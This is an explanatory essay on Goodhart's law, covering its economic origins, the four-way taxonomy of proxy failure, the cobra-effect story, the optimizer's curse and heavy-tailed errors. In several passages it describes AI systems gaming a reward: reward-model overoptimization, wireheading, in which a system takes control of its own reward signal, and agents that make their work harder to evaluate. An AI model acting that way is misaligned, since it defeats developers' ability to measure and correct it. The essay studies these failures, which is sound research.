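# How measures of impact and credit are gamed when they become targets

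## Goals, proxies and credit

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart coined it in 1975, half in jest, about monetary policy. It is now also applied to schools that teach to the test and to AI systems that score highly in training but fail at the task their developers intended. Anyone who pays for results faces the same problem, because results are usually hard to observe and the payer has to rely on some measure of them. When several parties produced a result together, the payer also has to decide how much credit to give each.

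Suppose a foundation wants the children of one school district to read well. It funds three organisations, one to train teachers, one to supply books and one to tutor children in the evening. At the end of the year the foundation estimates how many more pupils passed a reading test than would have passed without any of the three. It pays a fixed sum per extra pass and divides the money according to each organisation's estimated share.

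The *goal* here, written $G$, is for children to read well. The *proxy*, written $M$, is the number of extra test passes, which the foundation can measure and uses in place of the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, give every possible state of the world $s$ two numbers, $G(s)$ and $M(s)$. The decision-maker, whom they call "the regulator", knows too little to act on $G(s)$ and so acts on $M(s)$. A *Goodhart effect* occurs when optimising the proxy weakens or breaks the statistical relation between the two. They call this a "collapse", though often the relation only weakens.

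To divide the credit, the foundation needs something more. A *value function* $v$ gives, for each possible group of contributors, the value that group would produce. With invented figures, it might look like this:

| Organisations at work | Extra passes |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Teacher training | 30 |
| Books | 0 |
| Tutoring | 40 |
| Teacher training and books | 60 |
| Teacher training and tutoring | 60 |
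| Books and tutoring | 50 |
| All three | 100 |

A contributor's *marginal contribution* to a group is the value it adds on joining: $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ for contributor $i$ and group $S$. For the book supplier this is 0 if nobody else is at work, 10 if only the tutors are, 30 if only the teacher trainers are, and 40 if both are. Books achieve little until somebody teaches with them. So no single number is *the* contribution of the books, and any figure for the supplier's *impact* involves a choice of comparison. (Impact means a contribution to an outcome that somebody values. Some AI safety researchers use the same word for a system's side effects, which they try to penalise; that is a separate subject.)

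Only the last line of the table describes what actually happens in a given year. Every other line, including the zero from which the foundation counts, is an estimate of something that did not happen. The number of lines doubles with each new organisation, so ten organisations require 1,024. The psychologist Donald Campbell described this difficulty in evaluating government programmes at the start of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), where he noted that so many other projects may affect the same indicators that evaluators often cannot tell whether a given project had any effect.

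### Three uses of a proxy

The foundation could use last year's test scores to choose among existing organisations, and fund those that score at least $c$. Manheim and Garrabrant formalise this case first, as one in which the regulator admits only states with $M(s) \geq c$. Nobody changes their behaviour in response, but the scores can still be a poor guide, for instance because some of the organisations with the best scores were merely lucky.

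The foundation could instead announce that it will pay by the test, and the organisations would respond. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, an agent starts with its own goal, $G_A$, and the payment changes this to $G_A + M$. The foundation's goal, $G$, does not appear in the sum. If an organisation already cares about reading, $G_A$ includes some of $G$. Otherwise, it will raise $M$ in whatever way is easiest. *Gaming* means raising one's score in ways that do not serve the goal, such as drilling children on leaked questions.

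Or a developer could train a system on the test. Say the tutors commission a tutoring program, and a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the program's parameters in whatever direction raises pupils' scores. This resembles choosing, since the algorithm keeps what scores well, but the pool of candidates changes because each round starts from the results of the last, as in biological evolution. The search can therefore arrive at behaviour that nobody had seen when they checked that $M$ tracked $G$. Training resembles paying less closely, because the program can exploit a flaw in the test without wanting a reward or knowing that the test exists. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much optimisation power is applied to the proxy, which is why they single out AI.

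A remedy that works for one use of a measure may not help with another. Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder for organisations to respond to pay by coaching, but it doesn't reduce the role of luck when the foundation picks organisations by last year's scores.

### Goodhart, Lucas, Campbell and Strathern

The classic statements of the problem are about people who respond, and they make rather different claims.

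Goodhart's law came out of his work at the Bank of England. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank asked him to find out whether the demand for money, meaning how much money people would hold, could be predicted from incomes and interest rates. His 1970 results suggested that it could, both for a narrow measure of money, M1, and for a broad one, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main indicator. It also used the results as one argument for lifting direct controls on bank lending in 1971, because a stable demand for money would let it rely on interest rates instead.

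Within a couple of years the £M3 equation had failed. Banks now competed for large deposits, and bid so high that some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. The M1 equation kept working. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern abroad. In 1972–74 such equations performed poorly in most developed countries, and almost always worst for the aggregate that the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

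At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart joked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. His memoir gives a different wording, without "tend to".

The original evidence is suggestive but confounded. The Bank had changed its system of credit control just before the equation failed, the oil shock followed, and critics blamed loose monetary policy. The comparison between aggregates supports Goodhart's reading, since a general disturbance should have upset M1 too. But freeing the banks to compete would probably have affected interest-bearing deposits most in any case. £M3 also kept some value as an indicator, since it surged and fell back before inflation did. Goodhart reports that virtually all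 British monetarists took this as proof that broad money was the right thing to watch.

The American economist Robert Lucas reached a related conclusion by deduction. His *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) criticises a standard use of the large forecasting models of the day. These models predicted the economy's next state from its present state, government policy and a set of parameters estimated from past data. To evaluate a new policy, economists changed the policy in the model and left the parameters alone. But the parameters summarise how people make decisions, and those decisions depend on the policy people expect, so a change in policy also changes the parameters.

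His example of the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment, shows how. Sellers in his model cannot tell at once whether a higher price reflects demand in their own market or a general rise in prices. They therefore produce more only when inflation beats expectations:

$$y_t - y_t^{*} = b\,(\Delta p_t - \pi)$$

Here $y_t$ is output (in logarithms), $y_t^{*}$ its trend, $\Delta p_t$ inflation, $\pi$ the inflation people expect and $b$ a positive number. If $b = 0.5$ and people expect 2 per cent inflation, a year of 4 per cent inflation puts output about 1 per cent above trend. As long as expectations don't change, an economist will find a dependable trade-off in the data. But if the government aims at 4 per cent permanently, people come to expect 4 per cent, the term in brackets averages zero, and the extra output disappears.

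Nobody has falsified anything in this example, and the inflation figures remain accurate. Lucas grants that the models may still forecast well over short periods, but they fail as a guide to choosing policy. He also sees some hope of estimating how the parameters will shift when a government announces a rule and people understand it. Goodhart thinks his own law contains the core of this critique and goes further, because the authorities also respond to a target. Once they have set one, they want to show that they met it, and they may ignore it when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the outcome.

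Campbell's law holds that the more a quantitative indicator is used to make a society's decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more apt to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell illustrates both effects with police clearance rates, the proportion of crimes that a force solves. Police under pressure to raise the rate could leave complaints off the books until they had solved them, which made the statistic less accurate. A burglar caught in the act could also earn a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, it seems, many that he had not committed, which corrupted the justice process itself.

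Another of Campbell's cases is similar to the foundation's. In Texarkana, private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. When an outside evaluator discovered this, they replied that the agreed goal had been to improve scores on that one test. Campbell thought that achievement tests might well be good indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that making the scores the aim of the teaching ruined them as indicators.

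Campbell drew the same lesson about factories from the Soviet literature. Total weight and number of items had both been useful summaries of output before planners made them official goals. A nail factory with a target by weight made its largest nails, and one with a target by number made its smallest. Campbell hoped that using several imperfect indicators together would ease the problem, but noted that others doubted it. He fairly called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal", since the cases show that the corruption happens but not how often.

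Most people now quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That sentence comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's paper on the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that Strathern was following an essay by Keith Hoskin from the year before. Her example was the upper second, the second-highest class of British degree. The more an upper second becomes the expected result, the less it distinguishes one student from another, even if no student cheats.

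Strathern's version is the handiest and, taken literally, the least accurate, because it allows no exceptions. Goodhart's original footnote described a tendency, and Campbell's law describes a matter of degree. Campbell thought some indicators were relatively immune to distortion, including the American cost-of-living index, on which the government already relied. He also thought that the stakes mattered a great deal. Chicago protected its vote counts with elaborate precautions and its census with very few, but he still trusted the census more, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes and until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions.

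These writers were not thinking about choosing from a fixed pool or training a machine. Manheim and Garrabrant apply Goodhart's name to both, and acknowledge that their categories do not match the original discussions. They sort Goodhart effects into four kinds, according to whether the problem comes from noise, extreme values, the regulator's own intervention or another agent's conduct.

### Measuring the total and dividing it

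In the school district example, the foundation can misjudge the 100 extra passes before it divides the credit for them. Tutors who drill children on the test questions raise $M$ without raising $G$, as the contractors did in Texarkana. Campbell also mentions rumours that some programmes gave the opening test in a way designed to keep scores low, so that later gains would look larger. Each line of the foundation's table counts passes rather than children who can read, so any share computed from the table will reflect these errors, even if the formula is fair.

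Even if the test is perfect and every extra pass is a child who has learned to read, dividing the credit can still do harm. One rule that sounds fair credits each organisation with its marginal contribution at the moment it arrives, so the shares always add up to 100. But under this rule a book supplier gets no credit if it arrives first and credit for 40 passes if it arrives last. If the supplier cares about its payment, it does best to wait until the other two have started, and the children go without books in the meantime. The foundation is then paying for delay, even though it has measured the total correctly and nobody has falsified a figure.

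The Shapley value averages over all the orders in which the three could have arrived, which removes the reward for arriving at any particular point. But it also makes each share depend on every line of the table, and seven of the eight lines describe hypothetical years. To fill them in, the foundation would probably have to ask the organisations what they could have achieved without one another, and each has a financial stake in the answer.

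## Four ways a proxy fails when it is optimised

Somebody has to measure a result before a funder can divide the credit for it, and measurement can go wrong for several unrelated reasons. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in AI alignment, described "(at least) four" of them in an online essay. His paper with Manheim keeps the four classes (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) and adds subtypes and small formal models.

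An invented health programme illustrates all four failures. A ministry sends teams of nurses round the villages. Its goal, $G$, is for people to become healthier, but measuring this takes months of follow-up. So it uses a proxy, $M$, the number of people each team reaches, which the nurses can count at the end of the day. During a pilot, the ministry paid for the follow-up and scaled both measures so that the average team scored 100 on each. Almost every pilot team scored between 80 and 120 on $M$, and within that range $M$ predicted $G$ fairly well.

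### Regressional Goodhart

Suppose the ministry keeps the teams that reached the most people. Some of these are good teams, and some had a dry month or happened to arrive on market day. The simplest model is

$$M = G + \text{noise}$$

where the noise has a normal distribution. A team with a very high $M$ probably has a high $G$, but it probably also had good luck, so its $M$ will tend to overstate its $G$. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the most fundamental Goodhart effect, because no inexact measure can escape it.

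*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of how AI training goes wrong, gives the size of the overstatement. If $G$ and the noise are independent and normal, and the noise averages zero, then

$$E[G \mid M = m] = E[G] + (m - E[G])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If $G$ and the noise each had a standard deviation of 5 among the pilot teams, the fraction is one half. A team with an $M$ of 120 then has an expected $G$ of 110. Its count next year, with new noise, should also be near 110.

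The remedy is to apply this correction before believing the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant wrote with Abram Demski, describes it as replacing an unbiased estimate with a Bayesian one, which is closer to typical values. This removes the predictable disappointment but usually doesn't change the choice, since an option that scored 120 still ranks above one that scored 115 after both scores are corrected.

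There are exceptions. In one of the paper's examples, $G$ has a variance of 1 and the measure is $G$ plus or minus 10, at random. If $G$ is centred on zero, a reading of 9 almost certainly means a $G$ of −1, and a reading of −8 a $G$ of 2, so the option with the lower reading is almost certainly better. The ministry could also follow up the patients of its ten best-scoring teams. The follow-up will have its own errors, but they will be independent of the luck that put those teams on the list.

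*Embedded Agency* notes that Bayesian estimates are often too hard to compute and are trustworthy only if the assumptions behind them allow for the truth. The fraction of one half describes pilot teams under pilot conditions. The ministry can't use it to predict the results of a team with an $M$ of 300, or what will happen once it pays nurses per head.

### Extremal Goodhart

Even without noise, if the ministry searches harder, say by trying hundreds of new ways to organise a team, some of them will produce an $M$ far above 120, where nobody has compared $M$ with $G$. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relation between $M$ and $G$ no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into two subtypes.

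In *model insufficiency*, the true relation is the same everywhere, but the regulator has learned a simplified version of it. The paper writes this as $M = G(s) + G'(s)$ without defining $G'$, which evidently stands for whatever the simplified version leaves out. Suppose hurried nurses make mistakes, and the true relation is $G = M - (M-100)^2/200$.

| People reached, $M$ | Health gained, $G$ |
|---|---|
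| 80 | 78 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 120 | 118 |
| 200 | 150 |
| 300 | 100 |

Inside the pilot range the error never exceeds 2, so the ministry would reasonably take $M$ and $G$ to be equal. Reaching more people still does some good up to 200 patients, but every extra patient after that does net harm, and a team that reaches 300 achieves no more than an average pilot team. The same problem arises in machine learning when developers fit a simple curve to data in which the more complicated terms happen to be small.

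In a *change of regime*, the relation itself differs from one region to another:

$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{if } M > a \end{cases}$$

Suppose each team carries its vaccines in a cold box, and once $M$ passes 150, the nurses open the box so often that the vaccines spoil. With $x = 0$ and $y = -100$, a team at 150 has a $G$ of 150 and a team at 160 has a $G$ of 60. The ministry could have learned the relation perfectly up to 150 and still have had no warning of this drop. Similarly, in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a faulty instrument, a wind gauge may read too low at speeds above those its makers designed it for.

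The natural remedy is to optimise less. *Embedded Agency* describes a formal version called quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015. The ministry would start with a set of work plans it trusts on average, such as those experienced nurses would draw up. It would rank them by expected $M$ and pick one at random from the top fraction $f$. If the average error over the whole set is at most $c$, the expected overestimate of the chosen plan is at most $c/f$, because at worst all the error is in the top fraction. With an average error of 2, this limit is 20 when choosing from the top tenth and 200 when choosing from the top hundredth.

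*Embedded Agency* acknowledges the weaknesses. Somebody has to supply the trusted set and the value of $c$, and a smaller $f$ will seem to improve results until it fails, perhaps suddenly. Restraint also doesn't correct for luck, since the plans in the top tenth will still owe some of their rank to it.

### Causal Goodhart

So far the ministry has only chosen among teams and plans. It can also intervene by changing something to raise $M$. *Embedded Agency* gives a crude example of how this fails, in which someone carries an umbrella in the hope of making it rain. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three places where a regulator might intervene.

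A proxy can fail when its link to the goal comes from a *shared cause*. Experienced nurses, for example, reach more people and also treat them better. If the ministry gives every team equally experienced nurses, the proxy $M$ and the goal $G$ may both rise, but $M$ no longer indicates $G$, because differences in experience were what linked them. Suppose that $M$ and $G$ each equal experience plus an independent error, and that experience and the two errors have the same variance. The correlation between $M$ and $G$ is then 0.5 before the intervention and zero after it. If the ministry keeps rewarding the teams with the highest $M$, it is rewarding them for differences due to chance.

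Another case involves an *intermediary* on the path from goal to proxy. People who get better recommend the nurses to their neighbours, who fill the waiting room. The ministry notices that full waiting rooms go with good results, so it fills them by giving rice to anyone who attends. Most of the newcomers are healthy and come for the rice. $M$ no longer depends on $G$, though $G$ need not fall.

The ministry could also set *the metric itself*, for instance by redefining "reached" to include anyone who heard its radio broadcasts.

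Causal effects can occur even when the optimiser has accurate data. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a developer who puts many windmills in one area will change the wind there, even if the developer had a perfect map of the earlier wind speeds.

*Embedded Agency* offers only one way to avoid such mistakes, which is to get the counterfactuals right. This means knowing what would happen if one acted, rather than which things usually occur together. The ministry can come close with a randomised trial, handing out rice in half the villages, chosen by lot, and then tracking people's health rather than their attendance.

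Trials don't prevent the other failures. If the ministry tests twenty schemes and adopts the winner, the winner's result is again partly luck. A trial in which teams reach 100 people won't show what happens when they reach 300. And nurses who keep honest registers during a trial may stop once their pay depends on the count.

### Adversarial Goodhart

In the adversarial class, an agent whose goal differs from the regulator's breaks the relation between the proxy and the regulator's goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish agents who only know which measure the regulator will use from agents whom the regulator pays.

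They name their model of the unpaid case after Campbell's law. The regulator has the goal $G_R$ and the agent has the goal $G_A$. The regulator selects on $M_R$, and the agent, knowing this, acts earlier and selects on $M_A$:

$$M_R = G_R + X \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X$$

$X$ is the part of the regulator's measure that is unrelated to the regulator's goal. Suppose a company wants to sell a useless tonic. It pays for festival stalls for teams that carry the tonic, and the festival crowds raise those teams' counts. When the ministry later expands the teams with the highest counts, it also increases sales of the tonic.

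The product in the formula captures this. If $X$ averages zero, $M_A$ has no correlation with sales over all teams, because higher sales lower the product wherever $X$ is negative. But the ministry keeps teams with a high $G_R + X$. Most of these have a positive $X$, and among teams with a positive $X$ the product rises with sales. So the company's measure serves its goal only because of what the ministry does afterwards. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives a real example from electricity markets that set prices by a known formula. An owner of power plants can time their maintenance to move the price. Enron did this, legally according to Manheim.

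When the regulator pays for $M$, the agent may find a cause of $M$ that the regulator overlooked because that cause had not varied before. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a *normal cobra effect*. For example, nurses who entered each patient in the register once during the pilot can enter the same patient three times a week when they are paid per patient registered.

In a *non-causal cobra effect*, the agent only selects for high values of $M$. A team might keep to the main road, where the villages are large and most people are well. Every entry in its register would be true, but its selection would have the same regressional or extremal results as if the ministry had done the selecting.

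The remedies here aim to change the agent's behaviour. The ministry can audit the register by telephoning a random sample of the people in it, keep part of its formula secret, or pay in a way that gives nurses less reason to cheat. Even when nurses report honestly, the register can still mislead through luck or haste, so audits don't replace the other precautions.

The other precautions do not replace audits either. Manheim argues that limits on optimisation, including quantilization, can stop a system from exploiting others or overshooting by accident, but do not protect it from agents that exploit it. For example, if the ministry picks at random from the top tenth of teams, it will still pick a cheat when that tenth is made up of cheats.

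*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial failures tend to appear in roughly that order as optimisation grows stronger. Adversarial failures are also the hardest to predict, because an adversary has reason to behave well until testing ends. It is therefore easy to fix one failure and conclude too early that the measure is safe.

### Did anyone breed cobras?

The cobra effect is named after a story about colonial India, in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant rightly describe the story only as a "supposed" one.

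Officials certainly ran such schemes, and people responded to the price. The British Library's *Destruction of Venomous Snakes in India* (2012) recounts a trial in Bangalore in 1873, where Dr Edward Nicholson paid 8 annas for each cobra. One group of villages sent in bags of up to twenty at a time. When he cut the rate to 3 annas, far fewer arrived. Nicholson concluded that a low reward would not noticeably reduce the cobra population, and that a high one would lead people to fetch cobras from distant places and keep them alive until they could sell them. Importing cobras would raise the number handed in without making Bangalore safer, which would be a cobra effect without breeding. Nicholson was predicting this, and didn't report that anyone had done it.

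The evidence for breeding is much weaker. Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* traces the allegation to an 1873 newspaper, which doubted it in the same sentence. In 1877 the government of Bombay argued that higher rewards would encourage breeding, but cited no cases. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society about the practice, and the society's secretary called breeding in captivity "highly improbable". He thought the rumour probably arose because people who found snakes' eggs kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous and would earn the reward. The economist Horst Siebert coined the term "cobra effect" in 2001.

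The cobra story shouldn't count as evidence that cobra effects happen. The Friends of Snakes Society found no record of a breeding operation, although that doesn't prove that nobody ever bred a cobra, and the society is a conservation group that wants people to stop using the term. Campbell's account of the Texarkana contractors, who taught pupils the answers to the test that determined their pay, is a better example.

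### Cases that fit two classes

Chatbots sometimes give needlessly long answers. Developers often train them against a *reward model*, a program that learns from human judgements to score answers and then serves as the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses long answers to illustrate two classes of failure. If length itself improved answers throughout the reward model's training data but stops helping beyond some point, the failure is extremal. If length never helped, and informative answers just happened to be both longer and better, the failure is causal. The resulting answers look the same in both cases, but a developer could distinguish the two by padding some answers of ordinary length and seeing whether people prefer them.

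Manheim and Garrabrant might dispute the causal label. In their scheme, a regulator who overlooks a shared cause but only selects gets a regressional or extremal effect, and only an intervention produces a causal one. Picking the best of several finished answers is selection, while training looks more like intervention because it changes the system that writes the answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart and predicts that the two will behave alike in its experiments, so the label matters little for its purposes.

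In other cases, the type of failure depends on who counts as the regulator. Manheim and Garrabrant classify a teacher who alters grades as a causal case if the teacher is the regulator, and as an adversarial one if the teacher is somebody else's agent. Likewise, handing out the rice is a causal failure if the ministry does it, and a cobra effect if a team does it to earn more. This ambiguity is useful because a minister and a district officer looking at the same inflated figures have different remedies.

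The distinction between regressional and extremal failure also blurs when very large errors are fairly common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) keeps the regressional model, in which the proxy $M$ is the goal $G$ plus an error, but gives the error a thicker-tailed distribution than the goal. Among the highest values of $M$, a higher $M$ can then go with a lower $G$. Choosing the highest score is then a mistake, as in an extremal case, even though the relation between proxy and goal doesn't change at the extremes.

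*Embedded Agency* leaves open how to classify *wireheading*, in which an AI system takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal is meant to reward. It could be extremal, since ordinary actions leave the signal alone and only the very highest-scoring ones tamper with it. It could be causal, since the system's intervention breaks the link between the signal and the behaviour its developers want. It could also be a fifth type, which Garrabrant allowed for by writing that there are "at least" four.

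### Objections to the classes

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online response to Garrabrant's essay, accepts "adversarial" as a category but finds it far too broad, because the cases it covers have little in common except that somebody responded to an incentive. Some are incentives that point in roughly the right direction but go wrong at one spot. Suppose that people who earn up to 50,000 pay 10 per cent in tax, and people who earn more pay 15 per cent on everything. Somebody whose earnings rise from 50,000 to 51,000 then takes home 43,350 instead of 45,000, and is better off turning down the extra work. The category also covers rewards that are highest for an outcome the designer never intended, and executives at Fannie Mae who inflated reported earnings to get bonuses.

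Manheim replied to the critique by saying that he and Garrabrant had always described this class as less clear than the rest and in need of more work. They had already split it in their paper, and Manheim's follow-up describes five ways in which several agents can defeat one another's aims. Two of them need no adversary. Fishing fleets in different regions can each take a catch that looks safe locally and together destroy the stock, which he calls accidental steering. Scientists with compatible goals can spend so much effort competing for grants that research suffers, which is a coordination failure. In the other three, an agent optimises against a victim's known weaknesses, feeds it false or filtered information, or takes control of the system it runs on.

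*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes a simpler division into two regimes. In the "Goodhart regime", an agent shifts effort towards whatever a fixed evaluation covers, and the payer can reduce this shift by evaluating more. In the "Campbell regime", the agent also makes its work harder to evaluate. The paper presents its claims about the Campbell regime as conjectures.

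The objection that "adversarial" is too broad a category is right about remedies. Telephoning people in the register will catch a team that enters patients three times, but not one that keeps to the main road, because everything in that team's register is true. Classifying both failures as adversarial gives the ministry a reason to think about how the nurses will respond, but not enough information to choose a countermeasure.

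The same critique objects that the other classes have statistical definitions while "adversarial" refers to agents, which makes it hard to show that the classes are distinct or cover everything. The critic has mostly dropped this objection because no single formalism seems to fit. The classes do overlap, as Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge, because agents can produce Goodhart effects by any of the other routes. In his reply, Manheim went further and described every multi-agent failure as a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On this view, "adversarial" identifies who broke the relation, while the other labels identify how it broke. A team that keeps to the main road until its nurses are too hurried to treat anyone properly is both an adversarial and an extremal case.

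The list may not be complete. Manheim calls the single-agent categories complete, but neither paper proves that they are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes the taxonomy as separating the cases but "not fully formalising the problem".

The critique's firmest objection is that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law at all. If taller people are on average better at basketball, and a coach picks players by height alone, the coach won't get the best team. But height was an imperfect guide before the coach used it and is no worse a guide afterwards, so no regularity has collapsed. The correlation does usually weaken among the tallest players, but only because their heights differ less, and the critique doubts that Garrabrant had this effect in mind. The critique favours keeping the name for failures that go beyond the error expected from an imperfect measure.

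This is a correct reading of Goodhart, who was describing an equation that stopped working. It is also a problem for Manheim and Garrabrant, who define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, because in the health programme the expected $G$ rises by half a point for each point of $M$ both before and after the ministry selects. Their defence is that the gap between $M$ and $G$ keeps growing as selection gets stricter, and that no choice of measure avoids this. The result on thick-tailed errors gives them a better defence, because with such errors a measure of exactly this form does become harmful at its highest values.

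Regressional failure also belongs on the list because a ministry that doesn't know about it may well accuse honest nurses of padding the first year's figures when its top teams fall from 120 to 110 in their second year.

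## How much selection a proxy can bear

A measure that overstates how good the winners are can still be worth using. The ministry's top teams scored 120 and had an expected $G$ of only 110, which is still above the average team's 100. It is harder to say how strict the ministry should be, because picking the best of a thousand teams rather than the best of ten may bring a further gain, no gain or a loss. The result depends mostly on how large the measure's rare errors are and whether they tend to favour bad teams.

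### The best of 100 projects

Suppose a funder scores 100 projects and pays for the one with the highest score. Each project's score, $M$, is its true value, $G$, plus noise. $G$ and the noise are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

Since $G$ and the noise have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, a score of $m$ owes on average as much to one as to the other. The two parts add up to $m$, so

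$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{m}{2}$$

This is the ministry's correction for luck, often called *shrinkage*, with the two variances equal.

The scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.5, so the top score averages about 3.5, and the project behind it is worth about 1.8 on average. A funder who could observe $G$ directly would average about 2.5, and one who chose at random would average 0.

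| Projects scored | Winner's average score | Winner's average value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

With noise of this kind, searching more projects always helps, but with diminishing returns. Going from 100 projects to 10,000 adds about 0.95 to the winner's value and the same amount to how much its score overstates that value.

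### The optimizer's curse

Two decision analysts, James Smith and Robert Winkler, named this disappointment the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. It doesn't require normal distributions, or any bias in the individual estimates. Let $i$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the option that is really best. By definition $M_i \geq M_j$. If every estimate is right on average, then

$$E[M_i] \;\geq\; E[M_j] = G_j \;\geq\; E[G_i]$$

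The estimate for the chosen option is therefore too high on average, unless the estimates are accurate enough to leave no gap between estimated and actual impact. An evaluator could assess each of 100 charities fairly and still publish an inflated figure for the one a funder picks. If the funder pays per unit of estimated impact, it pays for 3.5 units and gets 1.8. Any rule for dividing the credit among that charity's partners then divides a total about twice as large as it should be.

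The curse is worse for options the evaluator has measured badly. Suppose one project scores 3.0 on a rough estimate with a noise variance of 1, and another scores 2.5 on a careful estimate with a noise variance of 0.25. The shrinkage formula gives expected values of 1.5 and 2.0, so the funder should choose the project with the lower score. The correction also depends on how much projects differ in true value. If $G$ had a variance of only 0.1, a score of 3.5 on the rough estimate would imply a value of about 0.3.

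### When large errors are common

Now suppose that one score in a thousand, at random, is 100 points too high because of a misplaced decimal point. With 100 projects, this lowers the winner's average value only from 1.8 to 1.6. With 1,000 projects, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one has the error, and a project with the error wins regardless of its value. The winner's average value drops to about 1.0, so the funder does worse by considering ten times as many projects.

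Real errors may have no fixed size. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Power laws are the standard example. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang showed how much heavy tails matter. They mostly assume that the error is independent of the goal, and examine how $G$ changes as selection on $M$ becomes stricter.

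When $G$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, selecting for a higher $M$ stops helping once $M$ passes 1. The chance that an exponential error continues for another point does not depend on how large it already is, so a higher $M$ gives no more information about $G$. If errors average 0.2, the expected $G$ is about 0.81 for every score above 1.

With a power-law error, the expected $G$ first rises as selection gets stricter, then falls back to the average of the unselected pool. This is because an enormous score is almost certainly due to an enormous error, and such errors are as common among bad projects as good ones. But if $G$ also follows a power law, with a thicker tail than the error's, the proxy becomes excellent at the top, because the most extreme scores then come from extremely successful projects.

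*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, which El-Mhamdi wrote with Adrien Majka, sorts such results into regimes:

| Regime | As selection on $M$ tightens |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | $G$ approaches its maximum, and $M$ stays correlated with it |
| Benign | $G$ approaches its maximum, although the correlation goes to zero |
| Weak | Expected $G$ stays below some level short of its maximum |
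| Strong | Expected $G$ falls to its minimum |

In the normal case, $M$ hardly helps to tell one project from another among the very top scores, yet stricter selection continues to raise $G$. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier paper used the labels slightly differently, calling the effect weak when the correlation among top scores is near zero and strong when it is negative. With a bounded goal and a power-law error, the effect is therefore strong by their definition but weak in the later paper, because $G$ returns to its average and not to its minimum.

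For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $M$ and $G$ over the whole pool, keeping a fraction smaller than $\sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$ can be counterproductive. Under this limit, the funder can narrow the pool to the top 48 per cent if the correlation is 0.9, and to the top 14 per cent if it is 0.99. Keeping only the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

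These figures are alarming, but they depend on the tails of the distributions. In the example of the 100 projects, $\rho$ is only 0.71, so the rule would forbid any selection, although picking the best of 10,000 still helps. Heavy tails don't always cause harm early, either. In one of the paper's examples, where both goal and error follow power laws, selection becomes harmful only at about the top four-millionth of the pool.

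Errors that depend on the goal can be worse. In the same paper, El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of $G$, but has a thicker tail where $G$ is lower. Selecting hard enough on $M$ then makes the expected $G$ fall without limit. They also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose designer underestimates how far past recommendations shift a user's tastes. Over 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designer's measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the highest true score available was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer this as evidence about real platforms, but it shows that a measure can have a correlation of 0.8 with the goal and still select a version far worse than the best available.

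### Staying close to a trusted system

AI developers try to limit such damage by restricting how far a system may move from its starting point. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they adjust a language model to score highly on a reward model. They usually subtract a penalty proportional to the *KL divergence* between the new model $P$ and the original $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

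The KL divergence of the new model from the original is zero when both give every answer with the same probability, and large when the new model often gives answers that the original almost never gave. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Sampling 100 answers from the original model and keeping the best gives a divergence of about 3.6 nats.

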